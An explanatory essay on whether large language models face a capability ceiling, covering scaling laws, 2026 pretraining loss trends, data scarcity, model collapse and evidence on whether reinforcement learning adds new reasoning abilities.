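# Do large language models have a capability ceiling, and what would general agentic intelligence require?

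## What does it mean to say that language models have a ceiling?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It reads text as tokens, each about a word or part of a word, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. For years developers made the models more capable mainly by training bigger networks on more data with more computing power. Since 2024 developers have also trained models to reason in writing before answering.

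Researchers disagree about how far scaling can take language models. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks that scaling alone will never bring them to the level of human intelligence, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030.

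A capability ceiling is a level of ability that a given way of building AI cannot pass at any realistic scale. The level in dispute is general agentic intelligence, which is the ability to choose sub-goals, plan, act and learn over long periods in unfamiliar fields without human help. Many writers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for something close to this, though some of their definitions require less. Much of the argument depends on what "a given way of building AI" includes.

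### From text prediction to reasoning

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train the network to predict each next token in an enormous body of text and, increasingly, images and sound. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to make the right tokens a little more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes pretraining on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

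Developers track progress with the loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in data it was not trained on. The loss for a single token is one bit if the model gave the actual token a probability of one half, and about ten bits if it gave it one in a thousand. The model's loss is the average over all tokens, and lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from model size, amount of data and computing power.

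Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Further training on examples of good answers, and on people's preferences between answers, fixes much of that. The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts tasks with checkable results, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass tests. An automatic check marks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more probable, so nobody has to write out solutions for the model to copy. In 2016 LeCun compared learning by prediction to a cake and reinforcement learning to the cherry on top. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* applies the comparison to today's models, with the caveat that reinforcement learning for agents may now be too large a part of training to count as the cherry, at least in computing power.

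This training also made models much better at using a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Each run through the network's layers, called a forward pass, produces one token, so a model that answers at once can do very little computation first. Writing out its reasoning gives the model a forward pass for every token of that reasoning, and each token becomes input for the next, so partial results stay available. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until ground and stays dry until drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, rejected the pencil and candle because they had little to do with being up high or being drowned, and chose the coffee bean.

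### One bug through the agent loop

An agent is a model run in a loop with tools, so that it acts, sees the result and acts again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. An ordinary program, the harness, assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool. The harness runs any requested tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

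Suppose an online shop's billing code crashes whenever a customer has no discount, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The harness puts the request into a prompt along with general instructions, a list of tools, the agent's permissions and the name of the current folder. The model writes a few lines of reasoning and requests a search for "discount" in the code. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the prompt. The model then requests one of the files, which multiplies the price by a number that may not exist, and requests an edit that treats a missing discount as zero. Next it requests a run of the tests. One fails because a different function, which prints the discount as a percentage, crashes on the same empty field. The error message goes into the prompt, the model requests a second edit and another run, and all the tests pass. The model then writes the developer a short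 message with no tool request, which ends the loop.

The agent found the second fault by acting and observing the result, which is much more than predicting text from the web. But the job did not change its weights. Whatever it "learned" about the billing code was in the prompt, which has a maximum length called the context window. On a long job, the history can approach that limit, so the harness replaces the history with a shorter stand-in, as Bolin explains. Many agents also keep memory files. This one might save a note that discounts can be empty, and the harness would load it next time. One of the main disputes is whether such notes can replace continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after deployment without a new training run.

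### Four different claims

People who say that language models have a ceiling may mean that the loss cannot fall further, that reducing it further would cost more than anyone will pay, that a particular ability does not improve with scale, or that the whole approach will not reach general agentic intelligence. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others.

The claim about loss is the easiest to check. Loss must have a floor because text is not fully predictable. No amount of training will let a model know what name a novelist is about to give a character. The claim must therefore be that models have reached this floor, or nearly. A larger training run that achieves a clearly lower loss on unseen text is evidence against that, and developers test it every time they do such a run. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) calls this measure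 the basis of progress in pretraining. But it is a blunt measure, because the loss is an average over all tokens, most of them easy to predict, and a small drop could mean better spelling of place names or better proofs.

Scores can keep rising while each further gain becomes much more expensive. If a test score rises by the same number of points each time computing power grows tenfold, three more such gains require a thousand times as much computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) noted this pattern in o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, whose accuracy on a mathematics competition rose in a straight line while the computing power used for reasoning rose exponentially. ARC Prize is a foundation that sets visual puzzles which are easy for people and hard for AI. Three months later, its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that a preview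 of the next model, o3, solved 75.7% of the puzzles with six attempts at each, for about $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts at each, it solved 87.5% for about $4,560 a puzzle, compared with roughly $5 for a person.

These figures concern computing power at the time of use, but there is a similar worry about the cost of pretraining. Getting the same result for less money would be evidence against that worry, and this is happening to some extent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a stronger model at a lower price per token than its predecessor. The price of a finished task would be a better guide, since a model with a lower price per token can use more tokens. How much people will pay also depends on what they are buying, so a price that is absurdly high for fixing a billing bug may be low for developing a new drug.

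Another claim is that a single ability, such as planning, learning on the job or judgment, stays flat while everything else improves. Scores on ARC Prize's puzzles were a clear example. They rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, despite a huge increase in scale. Then the training changed, and o3 jumped to the figures above. (OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public practice puzzles, which may have helped.) Progress in mathematics was even faster. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. Patel recounts that by the autumn AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Judgment is a better candidate today for an ability that stays flat. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's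 finding that its newest model overestimates the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

If scores on that ability rose as models grew, this would be evidence against a claim of this kind, provided the tasks were new to the models. LeCun often cites a question about whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. Many models recommended walking because it is close, even though the car has to be there to be washed. A falling failure rate across hundreds of unseen questions of the same sort would be much stronger evidence than a correct answer to this one, since a developer may have trained its model on it.

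LeCun's own claim, that the approach as a whole has a ceiling, is the broadest of the four. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), LeCun grants that language models excel at coding and mathematics, and says this is because such sequences are predictable. Most information in the physical world is far less predictable. LeCun points out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can in that world, and that no car drives itself everywhere, though teenagers learn to drive in hours. Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, but this does not change LeCun's view, and falling losses do not refute it.

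The argument's weakness is that a task language models will never do looks the same, for now, as one they can't do yet. Patel makes much the same observation, that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot do a video editor's job, and still sees no ceiling. Settling the matter would take a system built in the standard way that does well somewhere unfamiliar. Patel suggests timing how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil expects that by next year AI will beat any game on Steam, the large online games store, and will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, though his median date for full automation is as late as 2040. Success at laundry would weaken LeCun's case more than success at a game, which would weaken it only if the AI learned in roughly the hours a person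 needs, rather than from a million attempts.

### What counts as a language model

The kinds of system called language models keep changing, so a claim about them may not apply to later ones. In 2020, a model that had only ever predicted text was called a "large language model". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 still uses that term. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's successor designed three working electronic devices from scratch, made substantial progress on robotics evaluations, and in 30 hours turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

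The claim that pretraining alone has a ceiling is weaker than the claim that the systems built from it have one. Text prediction alone might well fall short of general agentic intelligence even if text prediction combined with reinforcement learning, images, tools and memory gets there. To rule out the combination, one has to argue that none of the additions fixes the underlying defect. LeCun makes this argument. According to *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, he regards tools, document retrieval and self-checking as abilities added from outside, which leave the way the model learns unchanged. That is a fair description of tools and retrieval but a poor one of reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights.

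LeCun's proposed alternative also blurs the boundary. It centres on a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action. But it keeps a language model to handle words, code and mathematics, so if it works, some people will call it a language model with a new part.

### Were reasoning models a paradigm shift?

LeCun also predicts that by early 2027 everyone will see the need for a paradigm shift. This looks unlikely, since that date is weeks away and Patel has just moved in the opposite direction. A paradigm shift is a change in what a system learns from or how it learns, not more scale or a better version of the same method. People who accept roughly that definition still disagree about whether the field has just had one.

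ARC Prize has given two different answers. In September 2024 it judged that o1 had moved from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, but that it still belonged to the broader paradigm of fitting a curve to data and that new ideas were still needed. In December, after o3, ARC Prize wrote that the new model "fixes the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm", the inability to recombine knowledge while working on a new problem. It also said that no amount of extra computing power would have got this result out of GPT-4. ARC Prize changed its verdict because o3 scored higher, although both o1 and o3 were language models that reasoned in writing.

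Commentators disagree about how much reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, differ from earlier language models. Wolfe, in *Demystifying Reasoning Models*, calls reasoning a "completely new paradigm", whereas earlier gains came mostly from pretraining larger models on more data. Early in 2025, the programmer who blogs as antirez objected to similar claims, pointing out that R1 predicts the next token like any other language model and has no separate reasoning component. A sister model, R1 Zero, learned to reason about as well as R1 through reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples, and another project needed only about 1,000 examples. To antirez, this suggests that most of the ability already came from pretraining. On this view, critics who had called language models a dead end were proved wrong by models like R1, which they then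 described as something other than language models.

Wolfe describes R1's training and antirez describes its network, and both are correct. By the definition above, reasoning models count as a shift because they learn from their own graded attempts as well as from text that people wrote. The shift was modest, and the laboratories made it without giving up language models. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists it as the 2024 landmark in a series that runs back through the transformer, the network design behind today's models, to the neural networks of the 1950s. It then raises the question of how far back in that series the next change would have to branch off. By the same definition, it would be another shift if a model's weights kept changing as it worked, so that fixing the billing bug made it permanently better at billing code, even if the model were still a transformer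 that predicts tokens.

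## Does pretraining at larger scale still make models better?

Pretraining is still making language models better at predicting text. OpenAI published the losses of its models in November 2026, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reported the losses for Claude in December. The loss has fallen over time at both companies. Both also improved their methods, so it is less clear how much of the fall came from scale. It is also less clear how much a lower loss adds to what a model can do.

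### What a scaling law predicts

A large training run is too expensive to start without predicting the result. Developers train a series of small models, measure their losses, fit a curve and extend it to the size they have in mind. The online textbook *Scaling Laws* explains that they trust this prediction because the loss falls in nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes as the network, its data or its computing power grows by many factors of ten.

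The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted loss, N is the number of parameters (essentially the network's weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A/N^a is the loss from using a finite network, which cannot store every pattern that would help it predict. B/D^b is the loss from training on a finite amount of text. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data.

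Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and chose the constants that best fit the results: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. They used natural logarithms, so a token to which the model gave a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, which equals one bit.

Chinchilla, the paper's own model, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is 0.083 and its data term is 0.163, which gives a loss of about 1.94. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, the terms fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss to about 1.81. This requires about a hundred times as much computing power, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Another hundredfold increase brings the loss to about 1.75.

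The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.12 and the second by only 0.06, which is what people mean by diminishing returns. But each increase also removes about half of the loss that could still be removed, and the formula has no point at which this stops. If returns from pretraining were falling off faster than this, new models would have higher losses than the formula predicts.

The formula also shows why a bigger network is not enough. An infinitely large network trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of 1.85. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion tokens, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and did better with a similar amount of computing power.

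The constants are less certain than they look. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from a chart in the original paper and found that the published constants fitted them poorly. Their own fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. The unrounded constants give these predictions:

| Model | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
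|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times both | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| A hundred times both | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The two versions predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla but diverge at larger scales. A loss of 1.80 would take a lot of compute under the 2022 constants and is impossible under the 2024 ones. Both sets of constants come from the same training runs, so a floor estimated this way is a poor guide to where progress will end.

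### The supposed wall of 2024 and 2025

In late 2024, people in the industry began to say publicly that scaling was faltering. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had predicted this since 2022, collected their remarks in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025). It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as saying that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities." Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed some scepticism about scaling laws because they are observations and not laws of physics.

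That year's releases seemed to fit this view. Lee (2024), in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, noted that the leading laboratories kept releasing surprisingly strong smaller models, but no dramatically better bigger ones. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, applied the idea to policy and warned that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the way to more advanced AI, just as evidence was growing that this approach "may be hitting a wall."

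In February 2025, Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 3, which used 15 times the computing power of Grok 2. Marcus tried it and found that it invented an earthquake in Montana and could not label the parts of a bicycle. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. Many users saw little improvement for the price, and OpenAI withdrew it from developers within months. GPT-5 followed in August, and the Second Thoughts blog post *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* called it "uneventful".

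Some of this evidence was weak from the start. A few silly errors are little evidence of a trend, and Marcus also counted the failure of Humane's wearable AI pin, which was a bad product whatever model it used. GPT-4.5 is more interesting because its pretraining worked. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives GPT-4.5's loss as 0.876, against about 0.904 for the earlier GPT-4o.

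GPT-4.5 lacked reinforcement learning for reasoning. That training requires a model to write out an enormous number of attempts, and each attempt takes more compute with a bigger model. On the hardware of early 2025, a laboratory could gain more ability per dollar by giving a smaller model this training than by pretraining a larger one. That was a good reason to pause scaling pretraining, even though scaling still lowered the loss.

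GPT-5 hardly tested pretraining at larger scale, so people were wrong to judge scaling by it. According to Second Thoughts, one of GPT-5's biggest changes was that the system itself decided how hard to think about a question. OpenAI's losses show that its base models had barely improved since GPT-4.

Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that AI as a whole began improving almost twice as fast around April 2024, measured by the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks. This acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models, so it is consistent with Marcus's narrower claim that more data and more chips would not be enough by themselves. But his expectation that reasoning would probably not rescue the industry now looks wrong.

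### OpenAI's loss series

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It contains the loss of each main base model since GPT-3.5, before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured these losses on part of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Loss then stayed almost flat for nearly three years, apart from GPT-4.5. GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-4. In 2026 loss dropped steeply, to about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and lower still for an unreleased model.

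These losses are easier to interpret as perplexities. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the chart uses natural logarithms, so perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 gives a perplexity of 2.69, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-6.2's perplexity is 2.14.

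That may seem a small return on four years and many billions of dollars, but the difference compounds. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the newer model gives the code that the programmers actually wrote a probability about ten billion times higher. (Both losses are far below Chinchilla's floor of 1.69 because code is much more predictable than ordinary web text. Losses are comparable only on the same data.)

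METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper fits two straight lines to OpenAI's series, leaving out the unreleased model. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, the drop in loss from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 would have taken almost seven years.

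OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and less to AI automating the work. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) gives a less dramatic explanation that fits this well. According to gw, it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research arriving at once. Once the pretraining problems were fixed, OpenAI had spare computing power, and five or six months was long enough for another very large run before GPT-6.2. gw thinks any other explanation has to improve on this one, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

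If gw is right, one company's difficulties caused the plateau, and catching up explains part of the steep fall. Extrapolating either trend very far would be a mistake.

Figures from other companies make it less likely that the fall is specific to OpenAI. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code, using the same tokenizer, and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Anthropic's curve, which runs from the first Claude to its latest internal models, also slopes downwards. But Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because Anthropic used its own data and units. Microsoft AI had already declared in June that "the scaling laws are holding" (*Microsoft Build 2026*, 2026), though a company is unlikely to express doubts in a keynote at its own conference.

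These curves plot loss against date, so they don't isolate the effect of scale. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training computing power. Companies have disclosed little about this, but Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each, much less than outsiders had assumed. Outside estimates for the original GPT-4, from 2023, are around 2 × 10^25, so most of these Claude models used less than about five times as much. By the 2022 constants, a fivefold increase in computing power removes only about a fifth of the avoidable loss. Better data and training methods must therefore account for much of the improvement in Anthropic's models.

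This matters for the argument about a ceiling because a scaling law describes only one training recipe, and a better recipe reaches a lower loss with the same computing power. Reaching a certain loss might take a thousand times more computing power with today's recipe, but a better recipe could get a model there sooner than that figure suggests.

### How far can the figures be trusted?

OpenAI's own code is a narrow test set. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the details that pretraining teams adjust. Raising that share would lower the loss on code even if the model got no better at anything else. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with GPT-2 and GPT-3, saying that their predictions of code are a poor guide to their general abilities because of what they were trained on. Results on several kinds of text, such as news, conversation and scientific papers,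 would show whether the 2026 improvement was general.

The set of held-out code is also small, but every model is tested on the same files, so an unusually hard file raises all the scores together and barely changes the shape of the curve. It would be a worse problem if the training data for the newer models included close relatives of the test files, such as later versions of the same functions, because those models would then look better than they are. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who has written critically about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Microsoft's result does not quite settle this, since it uses the same test.

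Another difficulty is that OpenAI has changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o moved to about 200,000. A larger vocabulary tends to pack more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict. Suppose a file is 1,000 tokens long and a model's loss on it is 0.90 per token, or 900 in total. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 900 tokens, an equally good model will look worse, with a loss of 1.00 per token.

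It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for the change. If it did not, the flat part of the curve probably hides some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The change would not explain the fall in 2026, because the vocabulary had already grown by then.

One remedy is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested for comparisons between companies. Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* offers another correction and applies it to models that anyone can download. Meta's Llama Scout scored substantially worse than models that use far fewer parameters for each token, so larger models don't always do better even on this narrow measure.

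Nobody knows the loss floor for this code. If it is 0.50, GPT-4 had 0.41 of avoidable loss, and GPT-6.2 has removed 37% of that. If it is 0.70, GPT-6.2 has removed 71%, and very little is left to remove. OpenAI expects the curve to flatten near the floor while each small reduction in loss brings a larger gain in intelligence. That may be true, but it is hard to test, because a flattening curve would be compatible with both rapid progress and no progress.

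### Does a lower loss make a model more capable?

Pachocki bases his case on the abilities that appeared as the loss fell. GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of a chain of thought. The large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics came after the loss fell below 0.8, including the results on open problems that OpenAI's models began to produce at about 0.76.

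The loss plausibly matters so much because a small drop late in training can improve a model's abilities more than a large drop early on. Most tokens in a program are easy to predict, such as closing brackets and names that appeared two lines earlier, and models learned to predict these long ago. Predicting the value that a function returns is harder, because the model has to work out what the function does. If one token in 50 is of this kind, and the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 10% to 90%, the average loss falls by only 0.044, even though the model has gone from usually failing to usually succeeding on these tokens.

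But a drop of 0.044 could also come from a model becoming about 4% better at predicting everything, including how OpenAI's engineers name their variables. Pachocki says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about two, but does not know what they will be. A forecast that named the abilities would be much better evidence, because nearly everything about AI has improved over the same years and would correlate with the loss anyway.

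Kaplan compared the losses that OpenAI published with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. IT之家 gives the figures:

| OpenAI model | Loss of the base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but very different scores. Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which happens after the loss is measured. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan, quoted by Faisal, concludes that the loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound."

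The table also gives some support to Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answered without first reasoning at length, so comparing them is fairer than comparing GPT-4.5 with o3. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by ten points. One pair of models is weak evidence, and these two also differed in other ways. But the comparison suggests that GPT-4.5's pretraining added some real ability, though less than reinforcement learning added at the time.

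There are also mathematical reasons not to treat loss as a measure of correctness. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss) is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on confidence. For example, a model that gets nine of ten yes-or-no questions right and is 99.9% sure of every answer has an average loss of 0.69, almost all of it from the one mistake. A model that gets only seven right, but is 60% sure each time, has a lower loss of 0.63.

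Over millions of tokens and a large fall in loss, such cases probably matter less. A lower loss is good evidence that a base model has improved, but little evidence of where it improved. The loss is also too incomplete to predict on its own what a finished system will do, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, tools and the time the model spends reasoning. This also weakens the case for a ceiling, since a long plateau in the loss, like OpenAI's, turned out to be compatible with very rapid progress.

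### Is there enough text?

Under the scaling laws, improving a model takes more data as well as a bigger network, and the supply of human-written text is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024, Epoch AI) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens (range: 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion), allowing for low-quality text and for using good text more than once. The paper projected that developers would use up the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if the trends of the time continued.

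The limit is not yet close at the sizes Anthropic has disclosed. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the estimated stock, and using the whole stock would take about 270 times as much computing power. The best ratio is higher for the many current networks that activate only some of their parameters for each token. At 120 tokens per active parameter, the same run needs about 45 trillion tokens, and using the whole stock would take about 45 times as much computing power. Developers also often train smaller models on more text than Chinchilla recommends, because small models are cheaper to run, and this uses up the stock sooner.

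Training on the same text several times helps, but with diminishing returns. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) trained models of up to 9 billion parameters and varied how often the data was repeated. Up to four passes were almost as good as the same amount of new text. After that, each repetition added less, and eventually further training stopped helping. Repetition helps because a model doesn't learn everything in a text on the first pass, but each pass leaves less to learn.

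Running out of text might also affect the average loss less than the word "wall" implies. With the 2022 constants, the data term at 300 trillion tokens is only 0.036, so unlimited extra text of the same kind could lower the loss by no more than that. This extrapolates the formula to about 200 times as much data as Chinchilla was trained on, so the exact number is unreliable. The estimate also concerns typical web text. Detailed records of how an engineer found a fault, or how a mathematician abandoned several approaches before finding a good one, are much scarcer, and more typical web text will not replace them.

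Developers therefore also train on synthetic data, which is text produced by models. The best-known danger is model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output for several generations. The text got steadily worse. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

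When a model is trained on text written by an earlier model, rare facts disappear first. If a fact appears in one of every thousand documents and a model writes 500 documents for its successor, there is a 61% chance that none of them contains the fact. In that case, the successor cannot learn it or pass it on. The successor will also learn any mistake the first model makes often as if it were an established fact.

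Few developers would train a model this way, though, because they still have the original text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in each generation, the damage was much smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, added each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing it, and the loss stopped climbing. Using synthetic data therefore does not inevitably cause collapse, but collapse is a real danger for a developer who cannot tell human text from machine text on the web.

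Synthetic data doesn't always add new information. A model that rewrites an encyclopedia article as questions and answers makes the contents easier to learn, but it adds no facts about the world and may add errors. New information has to come from outside the model, for example from running a program's tests or putting a proof through a proof checker. With checks like these, a developer can generate a million attempts and keep the few that pass. History essays and business plans have no such check, and filtering them with another model can let through the errors that model misses. Synthetic data therefore relieves the shortage most in fields where answers are easy to check.

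## Does reinforcement learning add new abilities or draw out old ones?

Automatic checks also make reinforcement learning possible. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss before this training but very different abilities after it, so the training clearly has an effect. It may teach a model new abilities, or it may only make the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. In the second case, pretraining limits what any amount of reinforcement learning can achieve.

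### How the training works

Suppose a developer turns the billing bug into a training task. The model writes eight complete attempts at a fix, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A program runs the shop's tests on each attempt and gives it a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.

If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. In a common version of the method, the training algorithm uses these differences to adjust the model's weights, making every token in the two successful attempts more probable and every token in the six failures less probable. The process then repeats on other tasks for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

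The check covers only the result, so if a successful attempt included pointless steps, training makes those steps more probable too. Only averaging over many attempts corrects this.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the weights don't change. For a task that the model solves once in a million attempts, only about 1 in 125,000 groups of eight attempts will include a success. If each attempt is 20,000 tokens long, the model has to write about 20 billion tokens for each success.

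Information theory gives the same answer more generally. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail result carries on average this many bits:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Chance of success | Bits per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00002 |

An attempt that can only succeed or fail provides at most one bit of information, and it provides that much only when both outcomes are equally likely. The model learns almost nothing from an expected failure or from a task it always solves. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on tasks that the model already solves some of the time, which is the main theoretical reason to suspect that it only draws out existing abilities.

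### Base models catch up when they get enough attempts

To test this suspicion, researchers need to know what a model could do before the training. One attempt per problem is a poor guide, because a model that succeeds one time in a hundred will usually look incapable. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

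pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, pass@1 is 1%, pass@100 is 63% and pass@1,000 is over 99.99%. Since nobody knows p exactly, researchers draw n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k attempts, chosen from the n, that contain no correct one. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over its problems.

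*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k to compare base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. The models tested on mathematics came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on mathematics with pictures showed the same pattern.

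Training can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve. For example, a base model might solve one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%. After training, it might solve the first in 90% of attempts and never solve the second. Its average score on a single attempt (pass@1) would rise from 5.5% to 45%. But if one success in 256 attempts is enough (pass@256), the base model would score about 96% on average and the trained model only 50%. Yue and colleagues saw something similar during one training run, where pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

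Yue and colleagues also measured how predictable the trained model's answers to two competition problems were under the base model's probabilities. The answers were about as predictable as the base model's own most typical ones. Because this test covered only two problems, the comparison of which problems each model could solve is better evidence. The problems the trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those the base model could solve.

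Some of the base models' correct answers could be lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American math competition used as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems that the base model had solved. They found at least one correct chain of thought for five of six AIME problems and for 24 of 25 problems in an easier set. Base models also caught up with the reinforcement-trained models in programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes all the tests.

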